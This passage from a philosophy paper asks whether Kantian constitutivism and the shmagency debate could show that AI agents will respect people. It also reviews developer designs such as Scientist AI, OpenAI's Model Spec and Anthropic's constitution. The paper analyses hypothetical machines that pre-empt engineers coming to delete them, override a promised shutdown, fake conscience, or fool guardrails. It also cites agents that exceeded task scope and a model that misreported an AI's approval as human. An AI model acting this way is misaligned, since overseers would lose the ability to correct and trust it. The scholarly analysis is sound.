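A constitutivist might say that the machine didn't really act. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* attributes to Korsgaard the view that anything that "chooses" irrationality doesn't choose at all, because it has failed to constitute itself as an agent. Constitutivism would keep us safe from wicked machines if it worked like the argument Robert Nozick once imagined, which was so powerful that anyone who rejected its conclusion would die. But this machine loses only its standing as an agent, and the pumps keep running. Like the bakery's cart, the machine now falls outside the norm's scope, so step 1 of the protective argument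 fails.

Alternatively, the constitutivist might say that the machine acted badly but is still an agent. Step 3 then fails because the machine has broken a norm that still applies to it, and the town has no water in either case.

Neither classification lets us predict that a machine will be safe. If a being that breaks the norm is not a rational agent at all, then "rational agents respect people" is true, but we can't know whether the machine is a rational agent until we see whether it takes the water. If a being that breaks the norm is a defective agent, we can perhaps establish beforehand that the machine is an agent, but that doesn't tell us what it will do.

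Korsgaard thinks that self-constitution comes in degrees, but she doesn't identify a degree of agency above which a machine would never do anything catastrophic. A single act by an otherwise excellent agent could cause a catastrophe. Korsgaard imagines a just person who keeps her word all her life and then, under torture, reveals where a fugitive is hiding. She was fully and unconditionally committed to justice, but she still failed. A machine could also sincerely commit itself to respecting people and fail under some pressure that its developers had never tested, such as the arrival of engineers to delete it.

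Pauer-Studer proposes a repair based on an analogy with basketball. A player who breaks a rule is still playing basketball, but the referee will eventually send off a player who ignores the rules altogether. Most wrongdoing is like breaking a rule. Someone who rejects the Categorical Imperative outright gives up his identity as a *moral* agent, because the principle is constitutive of the practice of morality and not of agency as such. This account allows for ordinary wrongdoing, but it also narrows the scope of the norm, since a machine that never joined the practice could still be a rational and very capable agent.

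Bachman (2018) similarly derives the moral law from shared agency, the kind involved in doing things together. A machine would probably have to share projects with people while it depended on them for steel and customers. If it later learned to do everything by itself, it might no longer share any projects, and the moral law might stop applying to it just when it was most dangerous.

### Moral judgement without moral motivation

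Dung finds a similar problem in moral internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. On the strong version, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated by it. Many philosophers accept only a *conditional* version, on which the judgement motivates someone if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Many also think other motives can override the moral one.

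The conditional version doesn't protect the town. If the condition is psychological normality, the machine might judge that it ought to leave the water alone and feel no motivation to do so, because it isn't psychologically normal. If the condition is practical rationality, a rational machine would have some motivation to leave the water alone, but its interest in paperclips might outweigh that motivation. Dung therefore grants the strong version, to make his task harder.

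The standard objection to strong internalism is the *amoralist*, a person who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it. He might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent advice, and Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they sincerely make moral judgements. On one account, the amoralist uses "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly "what people call obligatory". On another, he isn't competent with moral terms at all.

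According to Dung, none of these accounts attributes the amoralist's failure to a lack of intelligence. The amoralist fails to make genuine moral judgements because his judgements don't play the right role in motivating him, which could be true of someone brilliant. So the machine could write a faultless essay on why nobody should take the town's water and then take it. Strong internalism would be useful for safety if we could tell from the essay that the machine was sincere, but the best evidence of its sincerity would be that it didn't take the water.

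### Whether a better reasoner would behave better

The constitutivist can reply that a very intelligent agent would seldom be defective. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that very few great scientists of the time supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. Perhaps the intelligence that made them good at physics helped them to see through Hitler. The example is weaker than it looks, because the regime dismissed Jewish scientists, who needed no special moral insight to oppose it, and some very able engineers built its rockets using slave labour.

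Dung answers that a machine that saw the moral truth would still have reason to keep its present goal, as the paperclip planner did. This answer works well for a planner but less well for an agent that meets Korsgaard's condition, because such an agent can give up an end after reflecting on it. If there is a sound argument from agency to morality, a better reasoner is also more likely to find it and follow each step. So if the machine is a rational agent, greater intelligence probably makes it more likely to act morally.

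How much intelligence improves a defective agent depends on the defect. A cleverer version of Plato's money-lover would foresee and avoid the temptations that might make him lose control. A cleverer tyrant would also be better at avoiding distractions, and so would serve his obsession more reliably. Intelligence would reform him only if he used it to question the obsession. But an agent can always ask for a reason to follow a principle, so every agent has to stop reflecting somewhere. As *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* notes, most of us avoid Hamlet's fate by breaking off reflection and acting as best we can when events press us. A busy machine would have to do this too, and it might do so before questioning its goal of making paperclips.

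Very low rates of wrongdoing may also not be low enough. Suppose an agent does something terrible in a fraction $p$ of its grave decisions, and that the decisions are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ of them without doing anything terrible is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A person who goes wrong once in a hundred such decisions, and faces twenty of them in her life, has about an 82 per cent chance of never going wrong. A machine might be a hundred times as reliable, but if it ran much of the economy and faced 50,000 such decisions, its chance would be less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be, because an agent with a good principle might never do anything terrible. But then the outcome depends on whether the machine adopts a good principle, and its reliability in following principles doesn't settle that.

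### Arguing with a machine, and the human record

If the machine is a rational agent, people have the advantage of being able to argue with it, which they can't do with the bakery's cart. In the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent dropped a plan because another objected to it, though most of the agents' doubts changed nothing.

A machine that followed universal principles but treated reasons as private would accept that its engineers have a reason to switch it off, just as it has a reason to stop them, and conclude that it had better move first. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* quotes a similar case from Korsgaard, in which two people want the same object and each grants that the other has a reason to shoot him. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, so one person's reasons can have force for another, and argues that someone who treats reasons as private can't even stay at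 peace with himself.

Korsgaard uses the example of Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them but expects to become conservative before then. He signs a contract to give them away and makes his wife promise never to release him from it, even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles.

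This argument might worry a machine whose values were likely to drift. It would matter less to one with a stable goal, whose future self would want the same things. The critical notice also points out that a perfectly virtuous person might have to plot against her future self if she had good evidence that she would lose her moral sense. Korsgaard may still be right that reasons are public. But the engineers would have to convince the machine of this before it moved against them, and somebody else might be trying to convince it of the opposite. What the machine did could then depend on who persuaded it, as what Harriet does depends on Emma.

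Human beings are the clearest examples of rational agents, and most of them never do anything terrible, which is some evidence that rational agents tend to be restrained. But people also feel sympathy, fear punishment, and live among others who are about as strong as they are and whose help they need. A very powerful machine might lack all of these restraints. Absolute rulers, who have fewer of them than most people, have a worse record. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that even people with great destructive power can hold back. But most leaders who had these weapons would have expected their own countries to suffer in return, and a machine might not expect retaliation.

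### What respect for rational agency would secure

A machine that perfectly obeyed Kant's principles would not carry out the kind of catastrophe that Bostrom describes. Pauer-Studer explains that Kant tests a maxim by asking whether I could agree to how someone treats me if he told me his maxim. Killing people for their water or deceiving them until it was too late to resist would fail this test. Pauer-Studer gives priority to another version of the Categorical Imperative, which asks whether a maxim could belong to a community of rational beings living under common laws. Members of this community must pursue ends that are in principle compatible with one another's.

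A genuine rational agent might still take control of us for our own good. Kant's tests depend on what people *could* accept, and a machine might think that any rational person could accept being stopped from making a dangerous mistake. Kantians have a good answer to the crudest version of this argument, which is that respecting rational agents means letting them set their own ends, including foolish ones. Kant also condemned paternalistic government. The answer is less clear when one person's mistake would kill others.

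Korsgaard says that a good agent's maxims are only *provisionally universal*, because she is prepared to revise them if she meets a case she hadn't thought of. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* gives the example of a promise that she might break if the survival of the whole world depended on it. A machine that had promised to let its engineers switch it off might reason the same way if it thought they were about to cause a disaster. We should be grateful if it was right, but if it was wrong, it would have taken power from us because of a false belief, without any defect in its will.

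A genuine rational agent might also decide to replace us. Dung allows that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if that were morally good, and adds that we probably shouldn't resist in that case. A machine might conclude that our extinction was good if it valued the total amount of rational agency, since it could then replace eight billion humans with a larger number of better reasoners. But each rational agent is owed respect, and killing one to make room for two doesn't respect the one killed. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, also gives a reason to doubt that the replacement would be an improvement. She argues that nothing is good unless it is good *for* someone. If so, more reasoning wouldn't make the world better in itself, and being replaced wouldn't be good for us.

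This protects people, but it may not protect the human species. Suppose people came to prefer the company of machines and had fewer children in each generation, until no one was left. Humanity would have ended even if the machines had respected every human being. If nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, it is hard to say what would be wrong with this, except that the last people might be lonely or might mind being the last.

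If the machines were rational agents, they would also have claims. If there were a hundred of them for every human, and each agent had an equal claim to land and electricity, humans would be entitled to about 1 per cent of both. This could be plenty if the machines had greatly increased the supply of electricity and learned to grow food on very little land. If they hadn't, a fair division might leave us without enough to live on.

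## Whether developers could or would build optimizers that are not agents

A machine that was a rational agent could still harm people, and it would also have claims against them. Developers might therefore prefer to build powerful machines that aren't rational agents. Philosophers have argued for twenty years about a being of roughly this kind, but mostly about whether it refutes constitutivism, not whether a company could build one.

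### Enoch's shmagent and the usual reply

David Enoch introduced the shmagent in 2006. He grants a constitutivist such as Korsgaard her whole account of agency, then imagines a character who agrees that he can't be an agent unless he aims to constitute himself, but who is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and asks why he should be an agent instead. Enoch's argument relies on a comparison with chess. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) gives the example of a player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct move, but she should leave. The norms of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise have authority only over someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists cannot supply this reason.

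The usual reply is Ferrero's, that asking the question is already an exercise of agency. Unlike chess, he argues, agency includes every other pursuit, so someone who abandons a chess game to catch a train is still acting. Velleman similarly argues that a being without the aim that agency requires is in no position to demand reasons and would be "exempt from the force of reasons altogether" (quoted in Clark 2014, *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*). So if the shmagent argues with us, he is already an agent, and if he doesn't, we have nobody to answer. Ferrero adds that a real non-agent might happen to make the sounds of Enoch's speech, but that this would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot reciting it.

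### Why the reply does not reach a developer

This may be a good answer to Enoch, but unlike the shmagent, a developer is deciding what to make, not whether to be an agent herself. Suppose an engineer has two designs for the machine that will run the paperclip business. One could ask whether its goals deserve pursuit, and the other is a planner with a fixed score. She exercises her own agency in choosing between them, but she can choose the planner without contradicting herself. The planner never asks for a reason to be an agent, so it doesn't contradict itself either.

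Ferrero allows that there can be beings who aren't agents. His argument shows that the norms are inescapable for anyone who is already an agent, not that they are inescapable for everything that can run a factory. An aim can be compulsory for those engaged in an activity even if the activity itself is optional. Clark draws a similar distinction, though he uses it against Velleman. Everyone who searches for a dog must want to find that dog, but it doesn't follow that everyone who searches for anything must want to find the same thing.

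Silverstein denies that agency is inescapable even for us, because we leave it whenever we fall asleep. We can leave it on purpose only by acting one more time, but he points out that he can also leave his office only by doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. He also thinks that nobody enters agency for a reason. A sleeper, for example, doesn't wake up because she has considered the reasons for waking. If this is right, no argument could persuade the planner to become a rational agent, since it would already have to act for reasons in order to be persuaded, so someone or something would have to change how it worked.

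A constitutivist might still doubt that anyone could build a useful shmagent. Enoch says that shmagents are very similar to agents. Ferrero and Silverstein both object that if the features constitutivists describe are what make agents behave as they do, a being without those features should behave quite differently. Silverstein compares Enoch's claim to saying that the game of shmess is just like chess, except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Ferrero thinks that only extraordinary circumstances could make a shmagent look like an agent for long, because the resemblance would be an accident.

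An AI's resemblance to an agent would not be an accident, at least in whatever its developers reward, because they train language models on text that agents have written and then reward them for doing what a competent person would do. Ferrero and Silverstein were discussing what follows from the concept of a shmagent, so they did not need to consider someone trying to produce the resemblance. The planner hardly needs to resemble an agent anyway, since it can run a paperclip business without seeming thoughtful to anyone.

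Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, describes creatures that would be more useful still, which he calls *sophisticated shmagents*. One example is a population of intelligent, knowledgeable Martians. They weigh some facts more heavily than others and reach conclusions about what to do. Their beliefs and desires explain all their behaviour, and their psychology includes no maxims or universal principles. Leffler assumes for the sake of argument that Korsgaard is right about agency, so the Martians don't count as agents. He thinks they still seem to have reasons, and that this is a problem for constitutivism because it can't explain those reasons. Silverstein would say that such beings no more have reasons than squirrels do. The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because either way Korsgaard's argument doesn't commit the Martians to respecting anyone, and they could still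 be very good at running a business.

A machine could also produce all the outward signs of conscience. Ferrero imagines someone who only pretends to play chess and would make an illegal move as soon as it served her real purpose. If somebody forced her at gunpoint to finish the game, all her moves might look like a genuine player's. He uses the case to argue that nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, since pretending is something that agents do. But a planner can show the signs of conscience without intending to pretend. If expressing concern for the town earns a higher score, it will express concern, and to the engineer it will look like a conscientious agent until some other plan scores higher.

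### Norms that bind agents who have no reason to be agents

Silverstein and Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, give another answer to Enoch, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can escape agency. They argue that the norms of agency bind agents even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

According to Silverstein, the norms have authority over you because you are an agent, not because being one is good. They may recommend that you stop being one, for example by accepting a general anaesthetic or jumping on a grenade to save your comrades. Similarly, a country's laws can advise people to go abroad without losing their authority. The laws don't apply to people while they are away, but apply again when they return.

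Paakkunainen argues that facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent. If a hundred objects were the only red things in the world, they would be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with facts about the people who look at them, and the explanation wouldn't need another red thing. Anyone who thinks that reasons are an exception has to show why. Paakkunainen doesn't claim that this establishes constitutivism, which would still have to explain how agency gives rise to reasons even if Enoch had never raised his objection.

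If an engineer builds a rational agent, its obligations won't depend on whether she had a good reason to build it or on whether it is glad to exist. Similarly, a child whose parents had him for foolish reasons still has to keep his promises when he grows up. The norms therefore apply to the machine whether or not she convinces it that agency is worthwhile.

But the argument gives the engineer no reason to build an agent. Silverstein and Paakkunainen wouldn't regard this as a gap, because on their view constitutivism never needed to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. A constitutivist who adopts their defence makes the theory more secure, but abandons the one claim that might have given the engineer a reason to prefer the reflective design.

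The developer has obligations of her own, as the baker and his engineers did. She might adopt the maxim "I will build a machine that can't respect people, because it is cheaper." The people it endangers couldn't agree to that if she told them, so the maxim seems to fail Kant's test. She could instead build a trustworthy agent, a machine too limited to do much damage, or nothing at all, but any of these would be harder while competitors were gaining.

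### Whether a shmagent would stay one

If the engineer builds the planner, she may not be able to keep it as it is. Further training could make it more like an agent without anyone intending that. OLMo-3.1-32B, for example, acquired its ability to detect injected thoughts during training that its developers presumably meant for something else. Training could also make a system less like an agent. If users complain when a model questions their requests, its developers may reward it for not questioning them, which might weaken its ability to evaluate its goals. Since nobody has a reliable test for self-government, the developers might not notice either change.

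The paperclip planner would have little reason to rewrite its software so that it could drop its goal. An agent could more easily turn itself into a shmagent. Ferrero notes that some agents might be attracted to life as a wanton and deliberately try to become one. Silverstein asks whether someone should make himself unconscious so that torture or blackmail won't work on him. A reflective machine might do something similar with a simple edit. If its rivals kept winning concessions by arguing with it, it might replace its capacity to consider arguments with a fixed rule, so that arguing became pointless. The norms of agency would apply to its decision to make the edit but not to what the edited machine did next.

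The machine might also build successors, and whether they were agents could depend on how fast each kind multiplied. Suppose planners run factories and copy themselves to run new ones, so that their number doubles every month. At each doubling, through some accident of training, 2 per cent of the resulting machines are able to question their goals. These reflective machines turn down some of the work, and their own number grows by only 50 per cent a month. If there are $u$ planners and $f$ reflective machines this month, next month there will be

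$$u' = 1.96\,u, \qquad f' = 1.5\,f + 0.04\,u.$$

The ratio of reflective machines to planners then settles at 0.04/(1.96 − 1.5), or about 0.087, so roughly 8 per cent of the machines are reflective. Steady conversion need not turn the whole population into agents, because the planners multiply faster than the reflective machines. If reflection did not slow growth, the reflective machines would also double every month and would eventually make up almost the whole population.

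These numbers are invented, and developers or governments would probably intervene long before the ratio settled. But the numbers show why it matters whether reflection slows a machine down. They also show that an average can mislead, since if 8 per cent of the machines respected people, there would be more than eleven planners for each one that did.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest by contrast that systems of human-level intelligence may be able to change their values by reflection, as humans can. If so, they think, legally recognizing these systems as persons might be the only way to keep their values aligned with ours as they change themselves. They develop this argument in another paper. It may turn out to be important, but it is about systems that can already reflect, so it doesn't give the planner a way to become one.

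### What developers say they want to build

Some developers have published what they want from a machine, including whether it should have values of its own, though they don't describe their choices in terms of agents and shmagents.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern neural networks, wants to avoid building agents altogether. Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. A system is an agent in the engineer's sense if it has intelligence, ways of influencing its surroundings, and stable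 goals. Alexander and Simon describe Scientist AI as having as much as possible of the first and as little as possible of the others.

Paakkunainen imagines a similar shmagent when arguing against Ferrero. It never acts and has no use for practical reasons, but it can reason about philosophy. It could follow Enoch's argument and ask, out of curiosity, whether agents have any reason to be agents. A successful Scientist AI could likewise give an excellent account of what rational agents owe to one another, though none of it would apply to the system. This would be harmless, since the system would not plan to do anything to anyone.

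Scientist AI therefore isn't an optimizer, but it would contain much of what an optimizer needs. The bakery's cart chose its route by combining the probability of each outcome with a score. An accurate question-answering system could supply the probabilities, and a user could supply the score. Someone could ask the system which of a thousand plans would produce the most paperclips, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this cycle. The combination would be a planner, even though the question-answering system would still have no goal. The safety of the design depends partly on who has access to it.

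Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Suppose the paperclip machine proposes to take the town's water. The guardrail would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and the software would block the plan if the estimate was too high. The guardrail would have to make accurate predictions about a machine that might be trying to fool it, which seems difficult. But it wouldn't have to care about the town or persuade the machine to care, and no one would have to settle what an agent is.

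OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI does build agents in the engineer's sense, but under the late 2025 version of the Spec, they may pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. They shouldn't adopt other goals as ends in themselves, such as preserving themselves, avoiding shutdown, collecting resources or enforcing morality. They should use OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting humanity to interpret their instructions, but shouldn't pursue that aim on their own initiative.

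This is close to a specification for Korsgaard's Harriet, who governs herself by doing what Emma tells her, except that the Spec also requires models to refuse some harmful instructions. The Spec is mainly about conduct, so two quite different systems could satisfy it. One might have no values beyond following the Spec, while the other might have its own views but think it right to set them aside for now.

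The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 discusses training an AI to have no values of its own and to care only about conforming to some outside source. Anthropic acknowledges that such a system would have no values that could lead it to undermine human control, but gives several reasons against the idea. If the system ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethical grounding. Training for obedience and indifference might also affect the rest of its character in unwanted ways. Finally, people have long experience with minds somewhat like their own and almost none with very alien ones.

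Anthropic hopes that Claude will have good values and, on reflection, endorse them as its own, but it doesn't tell Claude simply to act on its own best judgement. During the present period, it also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even if Claude's ethical reasoning seems to favour undermining it. Anthropic describes these as two kinds of insurance, since the priority on oversight should limit the damage if Claude's values turn out badly, and good values should limit it if the commitment to oversight fails.

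| | Goals or values of its own | Whether it should endorse them | Whether it may revise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | As few goals as possible | The question hardly arises | It revises its theories about the world |
| A model under the Model Spec | No ends beyond those that follow from the Spec and its instructions | The Spec mainly asks for conduct | OpenAI revises the Spec |
| Claude under its constitution | Values such as honesty and care for others | Anthropic hopes that it will, after reflection | It may question them and report disagreement, but should not resist correction |

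Of these, the constitution describes the system closest to a rational agent in Korsgaard's sense. Its priority on oversight could be compatible with self-government, because people sometimes choose to be bound. A judge may apply a law she thinks mistaken because she believes that judges shouldn't overrule a parliament whenever they disagree with it, and Claude could support oversight for a similar reason. But an agent who can't reconsider a principle hasn't really chosen it. If training had simply made Claude unable to do otherwise, the priority would work more like the penalty for ruined flower beds in the cart's score. Anthropic acknowledges the related difficulty that Claude's endorsement of the document isn't strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shaped the endorsement.

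Training may also fail to produce the system that a developer's published document describes. Under the Spec, models should keep within the agreed scope of a task, but the agents in the July attack went far outside theirs. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest, but a Claude model presented another AI's approval as a human's. So OpenAI might aim for a system with no ends of its own and get one with ends that nobody chose. Anthropic might aim for an agent with good values and get a system that only writes well about values.

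### The pull from tools to agents

Scientist AI may seem safer, but not everyone builds it. The writer Gwern Branwen offered an explanation in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to the proposal that developers build only *tools*, which give people information and leave the decisions to them. The title is a joke about incentives, since the tools need not want anything. He argued that agents, in the engineer's sense, would outcompete tools for two reasons.

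One reason is that waiting for people is slow. Suppose a task takes a thousand steps of two seconds each. A machine working alone finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person takes thirty seconds to read and approve each step, the approvals add more than eight hours. In some jobs, requiring approval defeats the purpose. A driverless taxi has to brake before a passenger could agree to it, and hardly anyone would use a taxi service that required them to specify every turn.

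Gwern's other reason is that agents are better at learning and thinking. A program that recommends a diagnosis from whatever tests the doctor ordered will do worse than one that can order the most informative test itself. The same applies to choosing which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to look something up or run an experiment. These are all actions, so forbidding a system to act also makes it less intelligent. If this is right, maximizing intelligence conflicts with minimizing agency, though developers might still accept a less capable system for the sake of safety.

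Developments since then have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost everything people do. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents working at once. Companies still sell models that only answer questions, but the same model often becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of the pressure to build agents, because it would make other companies' agents safer to sell without having to replace them.

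Commercial pressure favours systems that pursue goals, but it isn't clear that it also favours systems that evaluate them. Few passengers would pay more for a self-driving taxi that considered whether their journey was worthwhile, and a company that bought a machine to sell paperclips would probably return it if it concluded that the world had enough. Gwern's argument is therefore a reason to expect more planners and language-model agents, but not necessarily more rational agents in the constitutivist sense. It gives an engineer choosing between a system that can question its goal and one that can't a commercial reason to build the second.

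There is some demand for judgement, however. No list of rules covers every situation, and a customer whose agent broke into another company's servers would face lawsuits. Developers can earn money by building systems that notice when a task has become harmful and stop. Anthropic's constitution says the company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because judgement can adapt to new situations. But the demand for something like a conscience probably has limits. Customers want an agent that refuses to commit crimes for them, but they might not want one that refuses legal but dubious work, such as advertising sugary drinks to children.

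### Whether it would be better to build shmagents

Even if developers could build either kind of machine at the same cost, they would have to decide which was better. One argument for shmagents is that they are more predictable. A rational agent can abandon the goals its makers gave it, perhaps for reasons they didn't foresee and wouldn't accept. A planner will keep to its score, so an engineer who knows the score and the planner's beliefs can work out what it will do, as with the cart's choice between the high street and the garden.

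This advantage depends on knowing the score the system maximizes. Nobody knows this for a large trained network, which could be a shmagent and still be quite unpredictable. Predicting that a machine will take the town's water also helps only if the developers do so before switching it on and then decide to leave it off. People, too, are often predictable because of their principles. Without knowing much about an honest friend's other goals, we can be fairly sure that she will return a wallet.

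In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales argues that if AI systems had moral status, designing them to serve us willingly would violate their autonomy. They could be wronged even if they were content to serve. If parents managed to raise a daughter to want nothing except to clean their house, we would still think they had wronged her, however content she was, because her contentment would be part of what they had done to her.

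The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised similar worries and, with Mara Garza, proposed a rule that designers should avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. Everything they build would then be either plainly a tool or plainly a being with rights. This would keep people from exploiting a person by mistake and from making great sacrifices for a machine that had no interests. The rule may be hard to follow, because the moral status of capable language-model agents seems unclear.

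Constitutivists have a particular reason to take these worries seriously. If Korsgaard is right, a machine that was a rational agent would have to treat us as ends, and we would have to treat it as an end too. A company that built such a machine to protect people from mistreatment would therefore take on duties to the machine. It would have to justify renting the machine out by the hour and deleting it when a better one arrived. Retraining is especially awkward, because the obvious remedy for an agent with dangerous values would be to change them, perhaps without its consent. Parents shape their children's values too, but they usually hope the children will eventually decide for themselves, and they can't rewrite an adult's values.

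The engineer could avoid all this by building the planner, as long as it wasn't conscious. If it could suffer, its moral position would be more like an animal's. A conscious shmagent would be the worst option for its makers, because they would have obligations to it without being owed any in return.

Alexander and Simon, by contrast, conclude that it is "doubly imperative" not to build capable systems that are agents in the engineer's sense but lack moral autonomy, which involves being sensitive to right and wrong and able to take responsibility. They call such systems "greater alignment risks" because these systems are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour by themselves. They add that if the law gave rights to some AI systems, the ones it excluded might become more hostile as a result.

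Their passing remarks don't establish much about rational agents. A planner seems almost certainly less likely than an agent to become moral by itself, since it could do so only by accident, but it doesn't follow that an agent is likely to. The comparison also holds capability fixed. A powerful planner may well be more dangerous than an equally powerful moral agent, but Scientist AI isn't a moral agent either, and Alexander and Simon suggest that a system like it could help with safety reviews. Constitutivist norms apply to neither the planner nor Scientist AI, yet the two would behave very differently. So the case for building non-agents is reasonable if they don't pursue goals, and much weaker if they pursue them relentlessly.

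Alexander and Simon mainly address a different question, whether AI rights are compatible with safety. Bengio and others have warned that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon reply that United States law could recognize an AI as a person and still require it to have an off-switch. An off-switch would suspend the machine and preserve its weights and current state so that someone could restart it later, whereas a *kill-switch* would destroy it. Suspension restricts the machine's liberty, as quarantine and pretrial detention restrict a human's, but it doesn't end the machine's existence. Courts already weigh people's liberty against the safety of others, and they could do so here if the machine received a fair hearing. Alexander and Simon don't recommend building such persons, and they accept that a ban might be better.

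The proposal's criteria for personhood include a firm inclination to act on appropriate moral principles and the ability to keep promises. This makes the proposal safer, because a machine that showed no such inclination would probably not qualify, so the law wouldn't protect it from being switched off. But a court would have to determine whether a machine was sincerely moral before it knew which rules applied, and a planner with enough to gain from legal protection would try to pass the test.

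A reversible off-switch is useful partly because a developer can use it without knowing which kind of machine she has built. If the machine is a person, she has detained it without killing it, and can apologize and compensate it if she was wrong. If it is a planner, she has stopped it. Alexander and Simon also think that a system with rights might cooperate with its own suspension, like a suspect who comes in willingly. A rational agent that trusted the courts could do this, but a planner would cooperate only if it expected a higher score from being switched on again than from preventing the shutdown.
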